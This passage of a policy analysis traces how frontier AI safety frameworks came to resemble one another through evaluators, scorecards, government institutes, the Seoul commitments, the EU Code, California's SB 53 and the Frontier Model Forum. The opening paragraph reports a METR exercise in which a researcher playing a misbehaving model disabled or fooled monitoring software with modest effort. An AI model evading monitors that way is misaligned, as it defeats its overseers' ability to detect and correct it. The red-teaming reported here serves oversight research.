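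It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

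METR gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence the public version could use. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. If the exercise continues, safety staff at all four companies will have good reason to prepare for the same questions, and their frameworks are an obvious place for the answers.

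### Standards for testing and reporting

Evaluators have begun to write standards for evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations launched in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. STREAM lists what developers should disclose so that readers can judge how rigorous their evaluations were. So far it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. METR staff contributed to both standards.

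These are templates for evaluations and reports, and neither specifies where a company should put a threshold. They could still make frameworks more alike, because a company that expects to disclose certain details will probably plan its testing around them. Government institutes have also considered templates for evaluators' reports. UK AISI records that attendees at a meeting of the institutes' international network thought such templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be.

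Developers are also writing rules for evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out how outsiders should assess models and their safeguards. An evaluator that wants OpenAI's business or cooperation has a reason to follow it, and may then use the same practices when assessing other developers' models.

The most ambitious proposal is for full audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. This overlap is expected because few others have done this work, but it means that the same people run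 the tests, advise the companies and define good testing.

### Scorecards as marking schemes

An outside scorecard can influence a company's framework even if the evaluator never speaks to the company, because a company that knows the marking criteria can write its framework to meet them. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade companies on 37 indicators for its summer 2026 index. For safety frameworks, it used four headings from SaferAI: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI, which had advised G42 on its framework, also supplied underlying evidence.

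The institute's survey comes even closer to giving developers a model answer. One question asks how much access outside testers had and offers five options, from the ordinary product interface to direct access to the model's weights. A policy manager who ticks a low option can see what the next one up would require. The institute also recommended, in almost the same words, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable and tiered by risk. If all three complied, their frameworks would become more alike even if none of them read the others' frameworks.

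There is little evidence that companies write their frameworks to get better grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed framework, but it was facing new legal requirements at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause, despite the reviewers' objections, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The reviewers don't use fixed weights, so a company can't work out how much a particular clause would raise its grade.

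A scorecard can also reward the wrong practice. The index credits no company with an independent review of its safety evaluations, because its assessment is based on each company's flagship model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered Claude Opus 4.6, not the newer 4.7. A company seeking this credit would commission a review for every launch, although METR considers regular assessments of the whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment.

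### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators depend on developers for access, and developers can take it away. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies usually negotiate access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that companies can substantially influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. OpenAI requires evaluators to get its approval before publishing pre-release results, and it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind published only its own summary of the outside findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company, too late to inform the decision to use it there.

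Control over publication does not always change the findings. After one OpenAI review, METR reported that it had made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone. A technical fix may help with access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage started after leaving OpenAI, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training its model to answer them, but the developer still decides whether to give the evaluator access.

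Payment from developers can also compromise an evaluator's independence. When the Future of Life Institute asked about financial ties, OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having none, but did not list Irregular, Apollo or SecureBio. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind gives a similar assurance. Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio also work for Meta, which should make them less dependent on OpenAI. But having several clients also gives an evaluator good reason to reuse its methods, which helps its tests spread among developers.

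METR takes no payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, according to its founder, Beth Barnes, though it has to compete with them for staff. It is funded by donations and accepts free access and computing credits from companies. Large grant-makers can influence which tests exist for companies to share. In early 2025, one of them, Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for work on capability evaluations and expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million to each.

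Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. No company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, and the fund's managers might prefer methods that every member already accepts.

Social ties between developers and evaluators are the hardest to remove. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires external review only once its models reach a very high level of capability, although the company is trying to arrange reviews sooner. An employee who led the drafting, writing in a personal capacity, said one reason for this limit was a shortage of suitable reviewers. Anthropic wants reviewers with no connection that could look like a conflict of interest, which is a much stricter test than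 owning no shares. But many of its staff are part of the AI safety community's social circles, and they could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. The employee also thought government agencies would be reluctant to judge a named company in public.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. An Illinois law will bar audits where either side has a financial interest in the other. Such rules address conflicts from money and employment much better than those from friendship or shared training. Reviewers who learned the subject alongside the people they review may overlook the same dangers, even if they are honest.

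Reviewers from outside the field would bring different assumptions, and a few have started to enter it. Deloitte worked on biosecurity for Meta, and an employee of UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Both companies have much less experience with AI models than METR or Apollo, and for now they would probably need to use some of the same tests.

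## Government institutes, summit commitments and the laws that followed

Government safety institutes test models much as METR and Apollo do, but governments can also ask companies to write a framework and, if that fails, require one. Britain asked companies for frameworks in 2023, Britain and South Korea obtained public promises from them in 2024, and the European Union and California made frameworks a legal matter in 2025. The pressure on companies grew each time, while the contents governments asked for changed much less.

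### Britain's request in 2023

The idea of responsible scaling reached legislators slightly before any company had published a policy on it. In mid-September 2023 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 294, a bill outlining legislation he planned for the following year. It would have made AI developers "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Developers would have had to disclose which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to make a model more capable. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, which then housed ARC Evals, and its founder Paul Christiano endorsed the bill.

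On 19 September Anthropic published the policy that Christiano and ARC Evals had advised on. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records that on the same day the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed Christiano to the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon became the UK's safety institute. Within about a week, Christiano had links to a bill, a company's policy and a government team. The same idea could have reached all three through him, but this doesn't show that he drafted anything for the British government.

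Donelan also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park that November. The UK Government asked about nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", and listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the companies had already made promises in July that covered six of the nine areas. Responsible capability scaling was not one of the six, so the request raised a subject that was fairly new to companies that had not been working with METR.

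On 27 October the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good answers might look like. Its section on responsible capability scaling lists seven practices, which cover all five of METR's components.

| METR's component | Britain's counterpart | What Britain added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Risk thresholds, set in advance and tied to testable observations | Companies consult outsiders, including governments, on where to set them |
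| Protections | Specific safeguards for each threshold | A second assessment of whatever risk remains |
| Evaluation | Risk assessments before development and deployment, then monitoring | Expert forecasts and evidence from earlier models count alongside tests |
| Response | Preparations to pause development or deployment | Warnings to customers that they might lose access |
| Accountability | Board approval, named individuals and outside verification | Reports to governments and to other AI companies |

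METR had published its components only a month earlier, and some details in the British guide also match them. METR wanted "specific observations" that would show a limit had been reached, and the guide recommends specific observations on which several observers would agree. The guide also uses ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation". Officials wrote that they had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout, so they could have learned these details in conversation as easily as from a website.

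Other parts of the guide have different origins. It suggests that a company might accept a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British health and safety law. It also advises companies to tell the government when a model meets a threshold and again before they release it, an idea more likely to come from a civil servant than an AI researcher.

The government called the guide a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. No company faced a penalty for ignoring it, so officials were mostly relying on persuasion, although a company invited to the prime minister's summit would have found it awkward to send nothing. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something several firms were already putting into action, which presented a very new idea as normal practice.

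OpenAI's answer to Britain adopted the contents of the "Responsible Scaling Policy" template but not its name. OpenAI (2023) announced on 26 October that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, with capability tests, a range of responses and a governance structure. It explained that it had avoided the template's name because a model can become much more capable without any increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI had obviously studied the template. It may also have begun work before Britain asked, in which case the summit mainly affected when it made the announcement.

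The same answer describes a joint board through which OpenAI and Microsoft approved the deployment of their most capable models, starting with GPT-4. OpenAI thought this board already had some features of a responsible scaling policy. Since the two companies had already been making deployment decisions together, Microsoft's later use of OpenAI's four risk levels is less surprising.

Google DeepMind's first framework used the British government's phrase "Responsible Capability Scaling", which differs by one word from METR's. The company also thanked METR for help, so the label and the advice may well have come from different sources.

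### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the following summit, in France. The text of the commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. OpenAI welcomed the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken", and the governments' announcement asked for frameworks only from companies that did not yet have one.

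The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments. The table lists each one next to the closest earlier text.

| Seoul commitment | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Britain's practice on risk assessment; Anthropic's tests during training |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to them | Anthropic's safety levels and buffer; OpenAI's risk levels; Google DeepMind's critical levels |
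| III. Explain the safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | Anthropic's separate measures for storing and deploying models; Google DeepMind's two sets of mitigations |
| IV. Proceed only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | OpenAI's limits on models' scores after safeguards; Anthropic's pause |
| V. Keep improving these methods and take account of best practice | Britain's advice to keep refining thresholds |
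| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Anthropic's named officer and reports to the board |
| VII. Be open about all this, with more detail for governments | Britain's practice on sharing risk assessments |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | METR's call for third-party critique |

Commitment IV is the closest to the companies' own rules. OpenAI already decided whether to deploy or develop a model by its risk level after safeguards. Under the Seoul text, companies do the same with "residual risks", and in the extreme they commit to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is about as strong as Anthropic's original promise, and stronger than what most signatories went on to write. But Britain's guide had also recommended assessing residual risk, so the drafters could have combined the rule from a government paper and a company policy without noticing which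 part came from which source.

The Seoul commitments reused parts of the British guide. Their definition of frontier AI repeats the guide's almost word for word, which is unsurprising because Britain was a host of both summits. Several of the additional "best practices" in the Seoul preamble, such as labels for AI-generated content and research on risks to society, also appear among the nine areas of Britain's request.

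Governments did add requirements of their own. Companies were to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to align them with international agreements. They were also to explain how they had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often gave no reason for setting a threshold where they did. Companies mostly delivered the parts they could model on a rival's framework, but were much less reliable at justifying their thresholds, which none of the pioneers had done well. If official pressure had driven the contents, one would expect companies to have been at least as reliable on the requirements that governments added.

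A footnote to the Seoul commitments allowed companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or other factors. Yet nine of the twelve published frameworks have capability thresholds. Cohere and Naver, both among the original sixteen signatories, published frameworks without them. The commitments can therefore explain why a company wrote a framework by early 2025, but the reason it organised the framework around dangerous capabilities has to be sought in the pioneers' texts or among advisers.

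Companies could also break the promise with little consequence, and some did. By late 2025, twenty companies had signed, but eight of them had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were also missing from METR's list of the twelve that did publish. Some of the eight may have decided that their models were too weak to need a framework.

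### The British institute's guide

The UK institute then told companies more precisely how to write the promised document. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised the thinking of companies, governments and researchers, and recommended that frameworks cover three core areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

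METR's components fit easily into the institute's outline. Limits and evaluation belong under assessment, protections and response under mitigation, and accountability under governance. But the institute's order and emphasis come from ordinary risk management, and are close to the four headings that SaferAI uses to grade frameworks. METR gives the question of whether a company will pause its own heading, while the institute lists pausing as one form of mitigation among others, where a drafter could more easily overlook it.

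The institute published the paper on 5 February 2025, two days after the first of that month's seven new frameworks appeared. The companies must have nearly finished their frameworks by then, so the paper can have had little effect on them. But in November 2024 the institute and GovAI had held a conference near San Francisco for companies that had signed at Seoul, to discuss the frameworks they were writing. Ideas could have passed from the institute to the companies there, and also the other way, since the paper summarises what companies already thought. A match between the paper and a February framework is therefore weak evidence of who influenced whom.

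The institute had no power to reject a framework, and Buhl and colleagues offered their paper as "a starting point for further discussion". This is professional influence of the kind DiMaggio and Powell described, even though the professionals were civil servants. A company's staff might plausibly take the advice because it was good, or because the institute would soon be testing their model. The second reason involves a mild form of pressure.

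### Testing agreements with developers

At Bletchley, a group of countries and developers agreed on "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release, according to the chair's statement (UK Government, 2023). The arrangements since then have been voluntary, and the American ones have grown.

The US institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

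The British institute has tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cyberattack skills, among other things. OpenAI lists both governments' institutes, along with METR and Apollo, as outside assessors that have helped it check key risks.

An institute with access to five competitors' unreleased models is very well placed to spread a template. Its staff learn which questions each company asks, and they can put the best ones to the others. The US government has asked CAISI to help develop best practice as well as test models, yet there is little sign that CAISI has influenced the text of frameworks. Its stated interests are national security and measurement, and it has issued no counterpart to the British guide on how to write a framework. If CAISI does spread anything among developers, it is probably tests, and perhaps a sense of which cyber and biological capabilities deserve attention.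 The British institute both tests models and advises on writing frameworks, much as METR does.

A government partner can also change what it wants, as CAISI did when it renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect what MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* called the Trump administration's priorities. METR could not have used a change of president to reopen its agreements with every client at once. The companies may have accepted the new terms willingly, but they also had good reasons to stay friendly with a government that regulates them and buys their products, so it is hard to call the relationship purely professional.

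### The EU Code and California's SB 53

Pressure became explicit in July 2025, when the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which tells developers of general-purpose AI how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

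California followed in September with a law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, the year before, although Senator Scott Wiener had described it as "light touch" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* has narrower aims. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework.

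Both laws ask for things that companies had been writing for up to two years.

| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 | Earlier company wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, defined by model capabilities and, optionally, other measures | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, in several tiers if the developer wishes | OpenAI's four levels, 2023; Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, 2024 |
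| The next level up | At least one tier that the model has not yet reached | No equivalent | Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, 2023 |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are among four that every signatory must assess | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon | Magic's "expert-level guidance", 2024; Amazon's "expert-level, interactive instruction", 2025 |
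| If the risk is too high | The developer does not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The developer follows whatever its framework provides | OpenAI's limits on deployment and development; Anthropic's pause, both 2023 |

The most distinctive of these is the Code's requirement that developers define a tier their model has not reached. This is meant to stop a developer from passing its highest threshold without a plan, and Anthropic had made nearly the same promise for the same reason. The Code is also stricter than the Seoul commitments, which permitted tiers based on capabilities but did not make them the norm. Most companies had already chosen to base their tiers on capabilities, and the Code made that close to an obligation.

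Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) quotes the phrase "expert-level assistance" from California's law. The phrase resembles ones that two companies and METR had already used, but it is also a natural way to describe advice on weapons. The wording suggests that the drafters had read some frameworks, as they should have.

Both laws also direct developers to one another's practices. Signatories of the Code commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and will often have to match at least the state of the art in their safety measures. In California a developer must explain how it takes account of national, international and industry standards. A company that might once have read a rival's framework out of curiosity or caution now needs its lawyers to know what other developers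 do, because the best current practice helps define what the law requires. This is coercive pressure that works through imitation, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of DiMaggio and Powell's three types.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code's safety chapter might show which practices will shape expectations worldwide. Most of the twelve companies sell in both Europe and California, so they had reason to adopt such practices before they were expected worldwide.

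### Who drafted them

The EU appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had "experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". They included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Markus Anderljung of GovAI; Anka Reuel of Stanford; and Marta Ziosi of Oxford, who later led the comparison of frameworks with risk-management standards. Some of their colleagues had worked for the British government on its institute.

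The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The intellectual groundwork came from a group of academics convened by Governor Newsom. The bill enacts the group's recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. However, in the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) stated that they did not argue for or against any particular legislation. They set out principles such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation under the motto "trust but verify".

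Three people who helped lead the drafting of Europe's Code also contributed to the report behind California's law. Reuel was in the report's writing group, while Bengio and Anderljung reviewed its draft, as did Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Reviewing may have meant only sending a page of comments, and the report had 24 reviewers from law, computer science and other fields. But because of this overlap, the EU and California both settling on published frameworks with thresholds can't be counted as two governments reaching the same conclusion independently.

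In September 2023, METR hoped that company policies would serve as a trial for later regulation. A month later, it wrote that it had designed them as a first step for companies, not policymakers. It also wrote that regulation should not simply copy them, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

### Courts and employers' procedures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when regulators take their standards from the organisations they regulate. American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act by creating grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and equal-opportunity offices, which the Act did not require. Edelman found that judges gradually came to treat these as evidence that an employer had complied. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations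 it governs.

Judges first mention an employer's procedures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant to whether discrimination took place. Finally, some defer to the procedures, inferring fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without asking whether it works. Edelman and four colleagues (2011) traced this process in 1,024 federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that deference increased over time. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and when judges had to rule on something they could not directly observe.

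Much of this fits safety frameworks. Companies built a structure before any law required one, professionals told them what it should contain, and governments then treated it as the natural form of compliance. Stelling and colleagues say that both the Code and SB 53 now rely on the frameworks, though they gave most of them low marks. Regulators also can't directly observe whether a model is safe, but they can easily see whether a company has a framework. The judges Edelman studied were most deferential when they faced the same problem.

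SB 53 fits her account most closely, because a developer sets its own thresholds and the state checks that it keeps to them. A vague framework is then safer for the company than a precise one, because a promise to consider appropriate measures is much harder to break than a promise to halt at a stated score. Zhu's finding that companies mostly weaken their commitments is consistent with this incentive, but much of the weakening happened before the law took effect, so the law can't have caused all of it.

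The comparison fails in other respects. Edelman's judges absorbed employers' procedures case by case over several decades, often without acknowledging it. European and Californian drafters adopted the framework openly, naming it in their texts, within two years of the first one. They had also anticipated it, as Wiener's 2023 bill shows. The companies did not invent the structure alone, either. METR designed much of it in the hope that governments would build on it, whereas the personnel managers in Edelman's research mainly wanted to protect their employers from lawsuits.

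The Code defers less to companies' own procedures than the judges Edelman studied did. It calls for measurable tiers, and the EU's AI Office can question whether a framework is adequate, so having one is not in itself a defence. Officials may not use that power firmly, however. Edelman's judges could also look behind a procedure and often chose not to, so she would have advised watching what officials accept in practice.

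### Resemblance after the laws

Suppose two companies both publish measurable tiers for chemical and biological weapons in 2026. Before the Code, someone could have asked whether they had shared an adviser. Now both would probably have such tiers anyway, because the law calls for them, so the resemblance is almost no evidence of a shared adviser.

The evidence quickly lost its value once the Code required every signatory to assess the same risks, which include cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment during 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September, two months after the Code appeared, but it had its own research on the subject and its staff may have wanted the section anyway. The law, its evaluators and its rivals are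 all possible reasons that Meta added loss of control in 2026. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but it still had to comply with the Act, and SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control.

This problem partly affects even the frameworks of February 2025. The EU's experts had published a first draft of the Code in November 2024, which already included a requirement for a safety and security framework. A company planning ahead could have consulted that draft when writing its first framework. Only the five documents from 2023 and mid-2024 clearly came before the legal text.

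Professionals still influence company frameworks under legal pressure, because they wrote much of the law. Their influence comes earlier, during drafting, so the useful evidence is who advised the drafters and what they had written before. If METR's idea reaches a company through the Code, METR has still affected that company's framework, perhaps more than it could have by offering advice. But the company is obeying the law, and would have adopted the idea even if it came from someone its staff had never heard of.

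Similarities in details that neither law specifies can still help show how templates spread. For example, neither law requires a developer to compare its model with the tools of 2021, or to describe a novice as someone with an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate compliance documents, so each company can now meet its legal duties in one document and keep its own policy in another. If their voluntary policies came to share a new and specific detail that both compliance documents leave out, it would be hard to attribute the similarity to a regulator.

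## The Frontier Model Forum as a meeting place for safety staff

Staff at competing developers can also share ideas by meeting directly, without a regulator or adviser as go-between. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a non-profit for this, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. Microsoft announced it eight weeks before Anthropic published the first safety framework (Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the announcement). In their launch text, *Our purpose*, the founders called the Forum "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety".

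### Members, money and working groups

The Frontier Model Forum admitted Amazon and Meta as its fifth and sixth members on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, where both promised to publish frameworks. It had the same six members in March 2026, according to a copy of its membership page in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years and to taking part in workshops. The company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, support third-party evaluations, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment. These conditions come close to describing a safety framework. Members would resemble one another somewhat even if they learned nothing at the meetings, because the Forum should not have admitted a company without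 such procedures. It can't have insisted on a full framework, though, since Amazon and Meta joined more than eight months before they published theirs.

The members' representatives are mostly policy executives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, among others. Safety researchers attend the workshops, but such executives probably have more say over what a company promises in public.

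The Frontier Model Forum's founders appointed an executive director in 2023. By 2026 the Forum had five working groups, on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. It also makes research grants through an AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement, and in February 2026 it reported on members' exchanges about threats and vulnerabilities. An idea that two companies shared in such an exchange might never appear in the Forum's publications.

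### From workshops to published papers

In July 2024 the Frontier Model Forum began a series on good practice with *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It based the series on interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member firms, and aimed to document what those firms already did. Its group on frameworks also consults outside researchers and policymakers, according to *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The Forum publishes the results as short issue briefs and, since April 2025, as longer technical reports on frameworks. *Publications* lists twelve Forum briefs between October 2023 and July 2025.

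Much of this work is agreeing on definitions. The Forum's first brief dealt with what red-teaming means. In another, the Forum distinguished between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often conflate, and warned that confusing them produces arrangements too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. Once six companies agree on a definition, all of them can use it in their own documents, and readers would have no way to tell which company proposed it.

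In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which named five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew them from the Seoul commitments, members' published frameworks and expert advice, and described the result as "a preliminary consensus among member firms".

METR's five components of 2023 are easy to recognise in this list. Limits have become thresholds, evaluation has become assessment, and accountability has become governance. METR's protections and response both fall under mitigation, so the question of whether a company will pause no longer has its own heading. The British institute arranged its guide similarly three months later. The Forum cited METR's 2023 post and METR's collection of common elements, as well as the policy of Magic, which is not a Forum member. The Forum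 was therefore passing on an outline METR had already circulated, but with the approval of six large companies.

The Forum suggested that companies might reassess risks at every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". The numbers almost certainly come from the testing schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were based on increases in effective compute, a measure of what goes into a model. The Forum seems to have mistakenly applied them to capabilities, though there is no agreed way to tell when a model has become four times as capable. If a company's framework repeated the mistake, that would be very good evidence that its drafter had used the Forum's paper.

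### Which terms came from which member

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) compares ways of deciding when a model needs closer attention. A company can set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It can also set a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. Aviation regulators do this, but nobody has the data to do it for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and the Forum noted that most frameworks used them.

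The Forum then added a fourth type, the outcome-based threshold. The company specifies an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could lead to it, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum credited this approach to a text that Meta had published on 3 February, four days before the Forum's own paper. Four days is little time to read about a new approach, discuss it with experts at other companies and revise a paper, so the Forum's staff had probably heard about it from Meta before the public did.

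The table follows four items from a member's text into the Forum's papers and onwards.

| Item in a Forum paper | Earlier text by a member | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| "Capability thresholds", November 2024 | Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Microsoft, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 |
| "Critical capability and risk thresholds", November 2024 | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", May 2024 | Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds", February 2025 |
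| Outcome-based thresholds, February 2025 | Meta, four days earlier | The Forum's own paper on biology, May 2025 |
| Autonomous behaviour as an agreed area of risk, June 2025 | Anthropic's trigger for autonomous replication, September 2023 | Meta's addition of loss of control, April 2026 |

The term "Critical Capability Thresholds" in Amazon's framework could have come from Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul text. But the Forum had used nearly the whole phrase three months earlier, in a paper reflecting a consensus that included Amazon. The Forum is therefore a likelier source than either of the other texts alone, although the match is only a few words long and all the documents were public.

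The term "capability thresholds" is much weaker evidence of the Forum's influence, because Google DeepMind and METR were both using it before the Forum did. Meta's addition of loss of control to its framework is also ambiguous evidence. In November 2024 the Forum saw no broad consensus on risks beyond weapons and cyberattacks. By June 2025, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* described an emerging consensus on autonomous behaviour as well. Meta's framework did not yet cover autonomous behaviour, so Meta's representatives would have known that it differed from that consensus. But Meta had other reasons to add loss of control, including California's law.

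The June report also introduced two umbrella terms. "Enabling capability thresholds" mark abilities that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards, and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether the company may go ahead once it has added safeguards. Meta's earlier description of capabilities "essential to enabling" a threat probably influenced the first term. The distinction is useful because companies had used "threshold" for both, and a model can cross the first kind and still be fit for release.

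### A biological threshold that suits everyone

The Frontier Model Forum's text most closely matches a member's in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). After discussions among its members and with biosafety experts from universities and governments, the Forum concluded that the six companies' biological thresholds were slight variations on one idea. Its statement of that idea follows Anthropic's clause almost phrase by phrase.

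| Part of the clause | Anthropic, October 2024 | The Forum, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "Significantly assist" | "Significantly enabling" |
| Attacker | "Individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | "Individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" |
| Act | "Obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" | "Obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats" |
| Compared with | "2023-level online resources", given funding and up to a year | "Other available resources" |

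The Forum's version of Anthropic's clause is vaguer where members disagreed. "Limited scientific expertise" covers Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" and Meta's actors of "low or moderate skill" as well as Anthropic's science graduates. "Other available resources" covers any baseline. A tester could try to apply Anthropic's version, but would need several more decisions before applying the Forum's.

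The Forum pointed out that every member qualified uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but that none of these words had a settled definition. It said this made it harder to compare safety between companies, and suggested that members agree on a definition. It also listed abilities that would be strong signs of danger, such as troubleshooting a weapons protocol or helping to acquire materials, and advised companies to weigh several kinds of evidence because a single test would rarely be conclusive.

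Developers still disagreed most about the baseline, meaning what to compare a model with. Anthropic and OpenAI each used the resources available in a fixed year, though they chose different years. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published later, all used whatever was currently available. Microsoft included models with downloadable weights, and Meta included other frontier models. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", a slow build-up of danger that a fixed baseline prevents.

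The three later companies all chose the looser, moving baseline. They may have settled on it together, since all three belonged to the Forum while writing their frameworks. But a moving baseline is also easier for any company that expects its competitors to keep releasing models, so each could have chosen it independently. After two years of membership, Anthropic and OpenAI still had not agreed on a baseline year.

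### Members and outsiders

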